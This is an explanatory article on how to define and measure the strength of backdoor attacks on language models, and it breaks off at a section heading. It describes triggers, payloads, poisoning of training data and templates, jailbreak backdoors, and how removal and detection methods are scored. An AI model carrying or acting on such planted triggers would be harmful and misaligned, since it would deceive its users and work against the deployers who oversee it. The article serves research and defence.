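# How to define and measure the strength of backdoor attacks on language models

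## Backdoors, threat models and the measures of an attack

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker has planted in a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a particular signal. In a language model, the signal might be an odd word, a fixed phrase, a topic or a style of writing. The model answers as its users expect unless the signal is present, in which case it does what the attacker chose. It might help with a request it would normally refuse, disparage a named person, or insert a web address into a summary.

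*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley et al., 2025) traces backdoor attacks to a 2017 experiment on image classifiers. The experiment put digital stickers on stop signs in the training images, so that the trained classifier misread signs carrying the sticker. The review found 65 later papers on language models that met its criteria. Real incidents are scarcer. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea et al., 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists Microsoft's Tay chatbot, Google's spam filter and the VirusTotal malware service as real targets of poisoning, meaning interference with a model's training, but none of these cases involved a hidden trigger in a large language model. Most of the evidence on how strong backdoor attacks on language models can be therefore comes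 from experiments in which researchers play the attacker.

"Strong" has no settled meaning in backdoor experiments. Many researchers use it to mean the share of inputs on which the backdoor works. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) uses "backdoor strength" for a weight in the attacker's training objective, which sets how hard training pushes the model towards the planted behaviour. An attacker could set that weight to its maximum and still produce a harmless backdoor.

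### What separates a backdoor from other ways of steering a model

An attack on summarisers illustrates the parts of a backdoor attack. In *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned (further trained on a smaller, more specific set of examples) four models to write short or long summaries on request. They had first altered a few of the examples so that when a request for a terse summary began with a phrase such as "Tell me seriously", the example answer was a long summary. The phrase is the *trigger*. The *payload* is what the model does when the trigger is present, which here is to write a summary several times longer than the user asked for. A model that learned from the altered examples is a *poisoned model*.

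Li and colleagues also trained *clean controls*, which are models trained on the same data without the alterations. On the controls, the phrase changed the length of a summary by less than 7%. On the poisoned models, it multiplied the length by 6.2 to 7.3 for legal cases and by 1.6 to 2.3 for news articles. The controls are needed to separate the effect of the poison from that of the word "seriously", which might well prompt a fuller answer from any model. A control has to go through the same fine-tuning, because a comparison with the original, untuned model would mix the effects of the poison with those of ordinary fine-tuning. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a matched control for every configuration in *ToxScreen*, a benchmark of roughly 800 backdoored models, using the same ordinary examples and none of the poisoned ones.

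Jailbreaks and prompt injections can have similar effects to a backdoor, but only a backdoor requires someone to tamper with the model beforehand. Vassilev and colleagues define a *jailbreak* as a prompt-based attack that aims to get around restrictions on a model's output. The attacker needs no prior access to the model, only wording that its safety training failed to cover. A *prompt injection* exploits applications that combine trusted instructions and untrusted text in a single input. For example, an email might contain a hidden instruction to the assistant that reads it. The email has to contain that instruction, whereas a backdoor's trigger need not contain any request, because the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) already encode the response. The categories do overlap in their effects. Vassilev and colleagues note that an attacker can plant a trigger that works as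 a universal jailbreak. An attacker can also deliver a backdoor's trigger by email.

Ordinary instructions complicate the definition of a backdoor. In a LessWrong post that accompanies ToxScreen, Hughes, Xing and colleagues point out that if a user puts "Respond Spanish:" in front of some text, the model responds in Spanish. They concede that this is mechanistically more or less a backdoor, since a short string reliably switches the model into a different behaviour. Nobody worries about it, because it isn't malicious. They infer that a defender has to know what harmful behaviour to look for, because a model contains a near-endless supply of such switches and a search for all of them would produce too many false alarms.

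The clean control rules out this example, because an untampered model obeys "Respond Spanish:" just as well. But suppose a company fine-tunes its own support assistant to answer in Spanish whenever a message starts with "ES-7". The control does nothing special with "ES-7" and the fine-tuned model switches every time, so any statistical test would correctly report a planted trigger. The switch is harmless because the company was entitled to set the assistant's behaviour and no one loses by it. Measurement can establish that somebody planted a behaviour, but whether that amounts to an attack depends on facts that a threat model records: who did it, to whom and with what permission.

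### The parts of a threat model

A threat model describes what an attacker can do and wants to achieve. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) divides it into the attacker's knowledge, capabilities and goal. A backdoor threat model must also cover who supplies the trigger, who is harmed and what the defender can see.

**What the attacker can alter.** A language model goes through several stages of training, and each offers a different way in:

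- *Pretraining text*, the huge body of mostly scraped writing from which a model learns language. Some datasets consist of lists of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy some of the domains on the list and change what they serve.
- *Fine-tuning data*, the smaller sets of instructions paired with good answers, which developers may gather from a large number of contributors.
- *Preference labels*, the judgments of people who compare two answers and mark the better one, which later training uses as its signal.
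- *The weights themselves*, which an attacker controls when they train or modify a model and then offer it to others.

Fendley and colleagues call tampering with the examples *data poisoning* and tampering with the training procedure *model poisoning*, and complain that researchers use "poisoning" for both. The difference matters when comparing results, because an attacker who runs the training can add a term to the objective that directly rewards the backdoor, while one who only contributes data has to rely on the model learning the pattern through the victim's own training procedure.

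Planting a backdoor takes more access than using one. In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) say that planting one requires at least "grey-box" access, meaning partial access to the system's internals, while using one requires only the ability to send prompts. The grey-box requirement looks too strict for data poisoning. The attacker in Li and colleagues' threat model contributes only a small fraction of the fine-tuning data and has no access to the weights, the training procedure or the deployed service.

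Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work on AI in industry and concluded that research on backdoors tends to assume an attacker who can alter an impractically large share of the training data. They sought people who build models or supply their data, and did not share the questionnaire with those who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, so the result applies more to in-house systems than to a model trained on much of the public web. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* names a foreign power, an employee of an AI company and a misaligned AI system as possible culprits, and an employee may have access that an outsider could not get.

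Threat models differ in **who supplies the trigger**. Sometimes the attacker or an ally does. Li and colleagues call this person an operational attacker and give the example of a malicious user who wants help with a chemical weapon. The attacker can also send the trigger into somebody else's system. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (2026), a company runs a poisoned model as an office assistant. The attacker emails the company a message with a few sentences in biblical or poetic style, and the assistant adds the attacker's web address to its summary or draft reply. In other cases, an honest user sets off the backdoor without knowing it exists. The trigger in *MetaBackdoor* (2026) is the length of the input, which a user could reach during ordinary work.

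The best trigger depends on who is meant to set it off. According to the glossary in Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy, a trigger has to be rare in normal operation, or users will grow suspicious. That suits an attacker who plans to type it in. Li and colleagues instead wanted ordinary users to set off the backdoor. When they used "Briefly summarize the above text" as the trigger, the poisoned models also wrote at length in response to many synonyms of "briefly", so honest users would set it off often. The clean models also wrote somewhat longer for some of these synonyms, so only the excess counts as the attack's effect. Responding to synonyms would be a flaw in a secret trigger, but it helps an attacker who wants to inflate strangers' bills.

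Backdoor attacks differ in who they harm. When a backdoor makes a model help with a chemical weapon, the victims are people who never used the model, and the user is on the attacker's side. If the backdoor instead makes the model write long summaries, the victim is the user, who pays for every word. Li and colleagues report that some providers charge five times as much per unit of output as per unit of input.

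Threat models differ in what the defender can see. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes and colleagues give the defender the model's weights and a description of the behaviour to worry about, but no training data, no knowledge of the trigger and no trusted clean copy. In *SpecGuard* (2026), the defender runs the service. Many services speed up a large model by having a small one draft the next few words for the large one to accept or reject, and the operator can log how often the large model accepts the drafts. The operator also has a little harmless traffic to establish a baseline but, like ToxScreen's defender, knows neither the trigger nor the training data. ToxScreen's defence does not use clean controls because someone who has downloaded a suspect model usually can't make a clean twin of it, as the experimenter who poisoned it can.

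### Three boundaries an attack can cross

A security boundary limits what one party may make a system do or access. Backdoors in language models can cross at least three such boundaries, each protecting a different party.

The provider, which is the company that trains or hosts the model, *limits what users may obtain* by forbidding certain uses and training the model to refuse them. A trigger that restores the forbidden help crosses this boundary, usually with the user's cooperation.

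*The user's claim to an answer that no third party has altered* is separate from the provider's rules. For example, a planted trigger might make a model disparage a company whenever someone asks about its products. This may not break the provider's rules, because the model would have written the same criticism for anyone who asked for it. But this user did not ask for it, and takes it for the model's ordinary answer.

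A backdoor can threaten *the deployer's control over its own data and systems*. The deployer is the business that builds a product on the model and connects it to documents, mailboxes or software. The payloads in *MetaBackdoor*'s threat model include leaks of sensitive information and of the system prompt, the standing instructions that the deployer writes for the model.

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks on generative AI by four objectives, which map imperfectly onto these boundaries. *Misuse enablement* means circumventing the technical restrictions that a system's owner has put on its use, so it closely matches the provider's limits. An *integrity violation* makes the system perform against its intended purpose and produce what the attacker wants. This covers both the altered answer and an agent (a model that takes actions through software tools) that acts for the attacker inside the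 deployer's systems. A *privacy compromise* is unauthorised access to restricted information, whether that belongs to the deployer, a user or the model's developer. An *availability breakdown* disrupts other people's timely access to the system and can harm both users and deployers.

The long summaries don't fit neatly into these categories. They use extra resources, as an attack on availability might, but the service stays up and the summaries are faithful to their sources. They seem to fit better as a breach of the user's claim, since the user asked for something short and a third party made the model write something long. Only the provider's limits, among these boundaries, are enforced by refusal, which matters for whether a strong attack must unlock something the model would otherwise refuse.

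### How the 2025 review describes and scores attacks

Fendley and colleagues describe any poisoning attack by four specifications. The *poison set* is the examples the attacker chooses to tamper with. The *trigger function* is the change the attacker makes to an input, and the *poison behaviour* is the change they want in the output. *Deployment* covers whether the attacker poisons data or the training procedure, and whether there is a trigger at all, since some attacks leave the input unchanged.

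Any of the first three specifications can be "concrete" or "meta". A concrete trigger is a fixed operation on the text, such as adding the letters "cf", while a meta-trigger is a condition that many different texts can satisfy, such as an unusual sentence structure. Similarly, switching a label to "positive" is a concrete behaviour, while "the answer contains an insult" is a meta-behaviour, a condition that someone or something has to judge. Li and colleagues' first attack has a concrete trigger and a meta-behaviour (the answer is long), and is deployed by data poisoning.

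The review then proposes six metrics.

| Metric | What it measures |
| --- | --- |
| Attack success rate | The average of a success score over triggered test inputs |
| Clean performance | The average task score on test inputs without the trigger |
| Efficiency | How success and clean performance vary with the share of poisoned training data |
| Persistence | The attack success rate after further training, a defence or a change of task |
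| Clean label | Whether a human would agree with the labels on the poisoned examples |
| Input and model stealthiness | How well the poisoned text, or the poisoned model, escapes detection by people or programs |

(The review's mathematical section counts seven, because it defines stealthiness separately for text and for models.)

The scheme clears up confusion over the word "stealthy". Fendley and colleagues found authors using it for four different properties of an attack: being hard to detect, needing little data, using correct labels and leaving normal performance unchanged. An attack can have any one of these without the others.

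None of the six metrics measures how much damage a successful attack does. The success score can take any value between 0 and 1, but it grades how fully the payload appeared, not the consequences. Averaging the scores also creates an ambiguity, since an average of 0.5 could mean that every answer was half toxic or that half the answers were fully toxic. Security practice normally considers severity as well as threat. Vassilev and colleagues, for example, describe risk as combining how far an event threatens a system with how severe the outcome would be. The metrics also don't directly count how often the payload appears without the trigger. Measuring clean performance won't reveal this, because a model can keep its full score on a reading test while insulting one user in fifty.

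### Calculating the effect of poisoning

Three basic quantities cover most experiments:

- **Attack success rate (ASR)** = triggered test inputs on which the payload appears ÷ all triggered test inputs
- **Untriggered rate** = untriggered test inputs on which the payload appears ÷ all untriggered test inputs
- **Change in utility** = the poisoned model's score on ordinary tasks − the clean control's score on the same tasks, both without the trigger

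All of these measures depend on a judge, the rule that decides whether an output counts. In ToxScreen, Hughes and colleagues fix one judge for each payload and apply it identically to triggered and untriggered answers. They use a string match for a one-word label, a trained classifier for harmful help, and another language model for hostile tone. Averaging the change in utility across tests can hide the attack's effects, since a gain of six points on one test and a loss of six on another average to zero even though the model's performance changed on both.

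To measure the effect of the poisoning, we need four rates, not just the success rate. We get them by testing the poisoned model and its clean control, each with and without the trigger. The numbers below are invented.

| | With trigger | Without trigger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Poisoned model | 92% | 4% |
| Clean control | 6% | 3% |

In the poisoned model the trigger raises the rate of the payload by 92 − 4 = 88 points. In the clean control it raises the rate by 6 − 3 = 3 points, perhaps because the phrase nudges any model slightly in that direction. The poisoning therefore accounts for

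(92 − 4) − (6 − 3) = 85 points.

The same numbers can be used to break down the 89-point difference (92 − 3) between a clean model without the trigger and a poisoned model with it. The trigger alone contributes 3 points, the poisoned weights alone contribute 1 (4 − 3), and the remaining 85 appear only when the two are combined. For "Respond Spanish:", this last part is about zero, since both models follow the instruction.

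Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, use the same decomposition on a finer scale. They measure the gap between the raw scores that a model assigns to the attacker's answer and to the correct one, rather than success rates. They tested three attacks that relabel the poisoned examples, using Gemma-2-9B-IT and a news-classification task. The trigger alone moved the gap by 0.3 to 0.7, the poisoned weights alone by 0.0 to 2.9, and both together by roughly 15 to 27. At least 86.6% of the movement appeared only when the two were combined, which is about what one would expect if these models contain backdoors.

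The subtraction has a weakness when the scores are percentages, because a rate cannot exceed 100%. Suppose a clean control already showed the payload on 70% of triggered inputs and 3% of untriggered ones, a gap of 67 points. Even a perfect backdoor could then score at most 100 − 67 = 33 points. A low score might mean that the attack is weak or that the trigger phrase already produced the payload without a backdoor, and readers need all four rates to tell which.

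Each of these rates is also an estimate from a sample. Hughes and colleagues use 100 prompts from each source when they test for harmful compliance, which is a common sample size. If the payload appears on 90 of 100 prompts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 83% to 94% (by Wilson's method, which is reliable near 0% and 100%). Two attacks that score 90% and 86% on 100 prompts may therefore be equally good. With 900 successes in 1,000 prompts, the interval shrinks to between 88% and 92%. Subtracting one rate from another combines their errors. If each of the four rates in the invented example came from its own 100 prompts, the 85-point result would have a margin of error of about 9 points either way.

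Low rates are the hardest to estimate from a small sample. If the payload appears on none of 100 untriggered prompts, the true rate is probably below 3.7%, but the test shows no more than that. At a rate of 3.7%, a service that handles a million requests a day would produce the payload without the trigger 37,000 times a day, often enough for someone to notice.

Testing a single poisoned model on 10,000 prompts gives a very precise figure for that model, but it doesn't show how much the result varies between training runs. Li and colleagues repeated their training with ten random seeds. For one small model, the triggered summaries of legal cases averaged 673% of the normal length, with a standard deviation of about 33 percentage points between runs.

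### What to measure when comparing attacks

Six quantities make different attacks comparable, and few experiments report them all.

*Frequency* is the attack success rate, interpreted alongside the rate without the trigger and the clean control. How often the trigger appears in real use is measured separately, and it matters as much as the success rate for a backdoor that relies on honest users to supply the trigger.

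*Severity* is the harm that one activation of the backdoor does. It has no formula, but a researcher can at least state which boundary the payload crosses, whom it harms and whether the harm can be undone.

*Specificity* is the extent to which only the planted trigger activates the payload. Random untriggered prompts test it poorly because they rarely resemble the trigger. Prompts that nearly match the trigger are a better test, and Li and colleagues' list of synonyms for "briefly" is a good example to follow.

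*Cost* includes the data, access, skill and money that the attack takes. The usual proxy is the poison rate, the share of training examples that the attacker has altered, and it needs a stated denominator. For example, Li and colleagues poison 2% of the examples that ask for a short summary, which is 1% of the whole set because each document supplies one short and one long example. Fendley and colleagues add that a higher poison rate usually raises the success rate but lowers clean performance, and that beyond some point the success rate stops rising.

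*Persistence* is how well the backdoor still works after further training or an attempt to remove it. The review defines it as the success rate afterwards, which leaves out the starting rate. A final rate of 40% is a small drop from 42% but a large one from 100%.

*Resistance to detection* can only be measured against a particular defender. The same backdoor might escape an auditor who can only send test prompts but be caught by an operator who logs every word the model drafts. A claim that an attack is stealthy therefore means little without details of who the defender was, what access they had, and how many clean models their detection method would wrongly flag.

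## Flipped labels and fixed phrases: two ways a success rate misleads

Attack success rates are simplest to calculate when the payload is a fixed output, such as a particular label or sentence. A program can compare each output with the one the attacker wanted, so nobody has to judge whether an answer is hostile or harmful enough to count. But the rate can still be badly wrong. It can be too high in experiments on text classifiers, because untampered models often give the attacker's label too. In experiments on removing backdoors, a model may keep refusing in slightly different words that don't match the expected sentence, which makes the rate too low.

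### Clean models that already give the attacker's label

Much of the early research on backdoors in language models dealt with classifiers, which assign a text one label from a short list, such as positive or negative for a film review. The attacker adds a trigger to some of the training texts and gives them all the same label, called the target label. If the attack works, the trained classifier gives that label to any text with the trigger. The attacker doesn't have to overcome refusals, because a classifier never refuses. The harm depends on what people use the label for. Mislabeling a film review matters little, but a moderation filter that labels hateful posts as harmless could do real damage.

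The first triggers were odd words such as "cf", which are easy to spot because they make a sentence less fluent. Researchers then tried rewriting the whole text instead. The *style attack* uses a second model to make a text read like the Bible, poetry, Shakespeare or song lyrics. The *syntactic attack* paraphrases the text into a particular sentence structure.

Style can be either the trigger or the payload of a backdoor, and the two are easy to confuse. In the style attack, biblical wording in the input is the trigger, and the output is an ordinary label. Style would be the payload if some other trigger made the model answer in biblical prose. A researcher studying a style trigger needs to check whether the rewriting changed the meaning of the input, and whether ordinary users might write that way by accident. For a style payload, the main question is whether the odd prose harms anyone.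 The success rates of style attacks therefore don't show that changing the style of the output makes a strong attack. Success rates on sentiment classifiers likewise don't show that changing the sentiment of the output makes a strong attack, because a backdoored classifier mislabels the tone of someone else's text and writes nothing itself.

In *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022) asked how much of these attacks' success came from the backdoor. They trained each classifier twice, once on clean data and once on partly poisoned data, and gave both versions the same triggered test texts. The table shows some of their results for BERT, a widely used language model from 2018. The last column is the second rate minus the first.

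| Trigger | Task | Clean model | Poisoned model | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inserted word | Film reviews | 8.92% | 100% | 91.08 |
| Sentence structure | Film reviews | 25.46% | 98.18% | 72.72 |
| Sentence structure | Offensive posts | 3.76% | 99.19% | 95.43 |
| Sentence structure | News topics | 6.02% | 94.09% | 88.07 |
| Biblical style | Film reviews | 79.98% | 94.70% | 14.72 |
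| Biblical style | News topics | 83.27% | 97.64% | 14.37 |
| Biblical style | Hate speech | 89.55% | 90.67% | 1.12 |

(For hate speech, Shen and colleagues print a difference of 0.12, which looks like a slip in the subtraction.)

They call the difference the *attack success rate difference*, or ASRD:

ASRD = |ASR of the poisoned model − ASR of the clean model|, both on the same triggered test set

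Of 1,000 film reviews rewritten in biblical style, the poisoned model gives the target label to 947 and the clean model gives it to about 800. The first figure on its own makes the attack look very strong, but the backdoor accounts for only about 147 of those labels. The rewriting alone would probably have produced the rest.

Shen and colleagues say that ASR significantly overestimates an attack if the clean model's rate is more than a quarter of the poisoned model's. Every style attack they tested far exceeds that threshold, with clean rates between 79% and 91%. The syntactic attack on film reviews barely exceeds it with BERT, but easily exceeds it with an older type of network, whose clean rate was 47.59%. On the other two tasks, ASR only slightly overestimates the syntactic attack.

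They offer two reasons why a clean model would give the attacker's label to restyled text. First, the rewriting may produce sentences unlike anything in the training data, so the model is guessing. When they rewrote film reviews as poetry, an automatic test for unusual text flagged 21.1% of the results. Second, the rewriting may change what a review means, making the target label correct. In one rewritten sentence, a film is "the great work of polanski" and the target label is "positive", which any competent classifier should also choose. They give examples of such changes but no count, so it isn't clear how much of the clean model's 80% these two reasons explain.

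A success rate of 94.70% is useful to an attacker whether it comes from the backdoor or from rewriting the text. Shen and colleagues argue that if the source doesn't matter, the attack belongs with *adversarial attacks*, which alter the input to fool a model that nobody has tampered with, and researchers should compare it with the best of those. An attacker who can get the label they want 80% of the time by rewriting the text gains only about 15 points by also poisoning the training data, which takes more work and adds risk.

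ASRD uses only the two triggered rates, so it ignores any change that the poisoned weights cause without the trigger. The loss is minor in the earlier invented example, where ASRD is 92 − 6 = 86 points and the calculation with all four rates gave 85. The 100% ceiling on success rates matters more for style attacks, because their high clean rates leave little room for a gain. On film reviews in biblical style, the clean model left 100 − 79.98 = 20.02 points to gain, and the backdoor gained 14.72 of them, or 74%. The syntactic attack on film reviews gained 98% of the points available to it. On hate speech, the biblical style gained only 11% of the available 10.45 points. Although the raw success rates of 94.70% and 90.67% look similar, the style attack seems to have planted a fairly effective backdoor in the film-review classifier and almost none in the hate-speech classifier. Shen and colleagues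 left hate speech out of their later tests of defences for this reason.

### Checking that the triggered text keeps its meaning

ASRD detects the problem by comparing models. Another way is to examine the triggered text itself. Cui, Yuan and colleagues, in *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning*, did so with OpenBackdoor, a toolkit and benchmark that they published in 2022. It reimplements 12 attacks and 5 defences, and it scores attacks on three measures:

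- *Effectiveness* is the attack success rate, reported together with accuracy on untriggered text.
- *Stealthiness* is how little the trigger damages the text. The benchmark measures the rise in grammar errors and in *perplexity*, which is high when a language model finds a text hard to predict.
- *Validity* is whether the text still means the same once it contains the trigger. The benchmark uses a program that turns sentences into lists of numbers, and calculates how similar the two versions are.

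Their scores for film reviews differ markedly between triggers. A negative score means the trigger made the text more fluent or more grammatical.

| Trigger | Change in perplexity | Change in grammar errors | Validity (out of 100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inserted word | +413.32 | +0.74 | 92.97 |
| Inserted sentence | −142.00 | +0.04 | 83.78 |
| Sentence structure | −167.31 | +0.71 | 66.49 |
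| Biblical style | +227.68 | −2.61 | 59.42 |

The inserted word ruins the fluency of a review but barely affects its meaning. Rewriting the review in biblical style damages its meaning the most. In the experiments by Shen and colleagues, clean models also gave the attacker's label more often for this trigger than for any other.

Validity matters for two reasons. Suppose an attacker wants to post a hostile film review that a backdoored filter will label positive, and the trigger is "I love this movie". A clean classifier might also label the review positive once it contains that sentence, so the success rate would overstate the backdoor's effect. The attacker also fails to post the hostile review they wanted, because it now contains praise for the film.

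Low validity can also make a backdoor look more persistent than it is. Cui and colleagues used six attacks that tamper with a model directly to plant backdoors in classifiers of short film reviews, then fine-tuned each classifier on a larger, clean set of long reviews. The success rates of three attacks fell from 100% to between 10% and 21%. The other three stayed above 60%. Of these, TrojanLM kept a success rate of 92.72% with a validity of 7.10, and another attack kept 77.08% with a validity of 50.00. These two had the lowest validity of the six, so some of their apparent persistence may come from the classifier correctly labelling text whose meaning the trigger has changed. This doesn't explain the third attack, which kept 61.02% with a validity of 89.29. Testing a clean model on the same triggered texts would show how much of each success rate is due to the backdoor.

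A similarity score is only a rough test of whether the correct label has changed. Replacing "good" with "bad" reverses a review's verdict by changing one word, yet a thorough paraphrase can change every word without affecting the verdict. People are better at judging whether the label still fits. *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (2023), which also uses writing styles as triggers, includes a human check of whether rewritten film reviews still deserve their labels. Human checks are too slow to apply to every text in a large test set.

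OpenBackdoor also supports the main finding of Shen and colleagues, but suggests that the effect is smaller than they reported. Cui and colleagues found that models trained without poisoned data still had success rates of around 20% on film reviews across four kinds of trigger. For biblical style, BERT gave the target label to 77.30% of triggered reviews after training on poisoned data, and to 29.02% when they removed every poisoned example before training. The backdoor therefore accounts for 48 percentage points, compared with 15 in the earlier table. The two sources differ even more on news topics, where the success rate without poisoning is about 5% in OpenBackdoor and 83% in the table.

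Both teams used BERT, the same datasets and the same style. Different poison rates can't explain the gap between their results, because neither clean model was trained on poisoned data. One team might have kept test texts that already belonged to the target class, but on a task with four equal classes, that would raise a clean rate of 5% only to about 29%. Clean models do give the attacker's label to restyled text, but it would be unwise to rely on the claim that they do so 80% of the time.

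### What later studies report

Neither correction has become standard. *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (2025), which builds triggers from subtler features of style, still measures effectiveness by attack success rate and clean accuracy. It adds human ratings of how subtle the triggered text is. *BadTemplate* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two metrics for an attack that needs no training. The attacker edits the file that formats conversations for the model, adding a hidden instruction to give a certain label whenever the trigger appears.

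A success rate can mislead when the test set includes texts from the target class, as it does in *BadTemplate*. Wang and colleagues use equal numbers of texts from every class, so a perfect clean classifier would score 50% on a two-class task and 25% on a four-class task. They state this baseline and include it in their tables, but a reader who sees only the headline rates could miss it. With a word as the trigger, Yi-34B scored 74% on a two-class task that separates spam from ordinary messages. If it classified all the messages in the target class correctly, it changed the label on only (74 − 50) ÷ 50 = 48% of the others. Phi-3.5 scored 47% on film reviews, which is below the 50% a perfect clean classifier would score without an attack.

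One of their results also shows a flaw in the formula for ASRD. When the trigger was a sentence, Mistral-Small gave the target label to 5.66% of triggered product reviews, against a baseline of 16.67%. The attack made the target label less common, but because ASRD uses an absolute value, the attack strength would be 11 points. Without the absolute value, it would be −11, and the minus sign would show the decrease.

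A few experiments on chat models also report how often the payload appears without the trigger. ToxScreen's companion post, *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, gives this rate alongside the success rate, and for most models with a single-token trigger, the payload never appeared without it. In BackdoorLLM, a benchmark of attacks on generative models, stylistic triggers produced weak results in alignment training, so they may be less effective in chat models than in classifiers.

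### Repaired models that refuse in other words

A clean control shows when a success rate is too high, but it doesn't help when the judge fails to recognise the payload, which can happen after an attempt to repair a backdoored model. In 2026, a researcher working alone repeated two removal methods from the paper *Backdoor Attribution* and re-scored the results.

The researcher fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat on a mixture of ordinary and poisoned examples. The trigger was "Current Year: 2024" and the payload was the fixed refusal "I am sorry. I can not help with that". This payload does the reverse of a jailbreak and harms the user, because the trigger makes the model refuse harmless requests that it would normally answer.

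Both methods depend on finding the *attention heads* that contribute most to the planted refusal. Attention heads are components that carry information from one part of a text to another. *Ablation* sets the output of the most important heads to zero. The *backdoor vector* method averages the activity of these heads on poisoned inputs, adds up the averages, and subtracts the result from the model's internal state at one layer. The original paper judged both methods by searching the answers for the exact refusal sentence, so a model that replied "We are sorry" instead of "I am sorry" counted as free of the backdoor.

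The researcher sorted the answers to 256 test instructions into four categories:

- *Good*: an appropriate and accurate answer.
- *Strange*: an appropriate answer that also contains something irrelevant or a minor typing error.
- *Wrong*: an answer that is false, misses the question or ignores part of the instruction.
- *Refused*: a refusal in any words, or an invented excuse.

Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, sorted the answers. To check it, the researcher labelled 280 answers by hand and agreed with the judge on 256 (91.4%). After reading the judge's explanations for the other 24, the researcher decided that the judge had been wrong in 13 cases and the hand label in 11, which gives accuracies of 95.4% for the judge and 96.1% for the researcher. Both figures are probably a little high, because the researcher counted every agreement as correct and read the judge's reasoning before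 settling the disputes. A second person labelling independently would have been a better check. Still, errors on this scale are far too small to account for the results.

From these categories, the researcher calculated a *behavioural attack success rate*, or BASR:

BASR = 1 − (share of good answers to triggered inputs after removal ÷ share of good answers expected without the trigger)

The denominator is needed because these models don't always answer well even without the trigger. A BASR of 0% means that the model answers equally well with and without the trigger, and a BASR of 100% means that it gives no good answers when the trigger is present.

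| Backdoor vector method | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Removal according to exact matching | 95% | 75% |
| Good answers expected | 65.63% | 73.83% |
| Good answers after removal | 30.47% | 20.70% |
| BASR after removal | 53.6% | 72.0% |
| Removal according to BASR | 46% | 28% |

For Llama-2, 30.47 ÷ 65.63 = 0.464, so the BASR is 1 − 0.464 = 53.6%. It was 100% before the repair, so the method removed about 46% of the backdoor's effect, compared with 95% when measured by exact matching. With 256 test instructions, the margin of error on the 46% is roughly 10 points either way.

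Even this comparison overstates how well the method works. The removal score of 95% comes from applying the vector at layer 20, where the exact refusal was rarest. At that layer, 69.5% of the answers were "Sorry. I can not help with that", which an exact match misses because it lacks the words "I am". The best results by the new measure came from layer 11, where the model gave ten times as many good answers and fewer than half as many refusals, so choosing a layer by success rate alone would have meant using one of the worse ones. If layer 11 produced good answers 30% of the time, layer 20 produced them only about 3% of the time, and the repair with the 95% score restored about 5% of the model's normal performance.

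Ablation did worse still on Llama-2. Switching off 32 heads reduced exact matches to about 65%, but the model still refused about 99% of the time. Exact matching missed refusals that were worded differently, including 58 of the 256 answers that were variations on "We are sorry". On Qwen2.5, ablation restored some good answers but also produced more wrong ones. In both models, it also damaged answers to ordinary, untriggered requests, some of which now received the payload, a refusal. A test that used only triggered inputs would have missed this damage. A conference reviewer had made a similar objection to the original paper, pointing out that anyone can reduce the success rate to zero if the model no longer has to be useful.

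BASR can err in the other direction, because it counts every answer that isn't good as a success for the attacker. If a repair damaged a model so badly that it produced only nonsense, the BASR would be 100% even if the planted refusal were completely gone. BASR measures how far the model is from recovery, which matters to its users, but it can't distinguish a surviving backdoor from damage caused by the repair. The share of refusals can, so both numbers are worth reporting, with and without the trigger.

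The exact figures may not carry over to other models or payloads. They come from one researcher's tests of two small models with one planted sentence. The researcher warns that the damage to ordinary answers may not occur in larger or more capable models. Refusals are also unusually easy to reword. Exact matching would work much better for a payload such as a web address, because an address with a few characters changed no longer leads to the attacker's site.

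Similar problems may affect other research on removal. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports that disabling single attention heads in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reduced the attack success rate by 38.2% to 60.2%. Those drops help to locate the backdoor, but on their own they don't establish that the model went back to giving normal answers. In classifiers, the trigger can keep working after removal but produce a different wrong label. Zhao et al. (2026), in *Don't Shift the Trigger*, found that this often happened with gradient ascent, a removal method that trains a model away from the planted answers. The success rate for the original label would then fall, although the trigger still made the classifier give wrong answers.

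## Triggers that unlock requests the model refuses

When the trigger is present, a model with a *jailbreak backdoor* helps with harmful requests that it would normally refuse. This payload is more flexible than a planted label or sentence, which stays the same whatever the user asks. The same trigger might produce a phishing email for one user and malware for another. Attacks like this suggest a test of strength called the *refusal criterion*, under which an attack is strong only if the trigger makes the model do something that the clean model would refuse if asked openly.

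With this criterion, researchers can separate attacks from harmless switches without ranking harms. A provider trains its model to refuse certain requests, so a trigger that gets past those refusals crosses a limit the provider chose. Triggers that make the model answer in Spanish ("Respond Spanish:") or in biblical prose do not meet the criterion, because anyone can get those responses by asking.

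A well-trained model refuses nearly all harmful requests, so the baseline success rate, measured without a backdoor, is close to zero. Refusals also look much alike, while harmful answers vary as much as the requests do. Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probe Before You Talk*, used this similarity to build a detector. It takes one harmful request that the model reliably refuses and joins it to each incoming message. The model still refuses if the message is ordinary, but often stops refusing if the message contains the trigger. A harmless request wouldn't work, because the model answers it with or without the trigger. Across eight attacks and three models, the detector's average score was above 99.6%, on a scale where 50% is guesswork and 100% is perfect separation.

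### Two experiments from 2023

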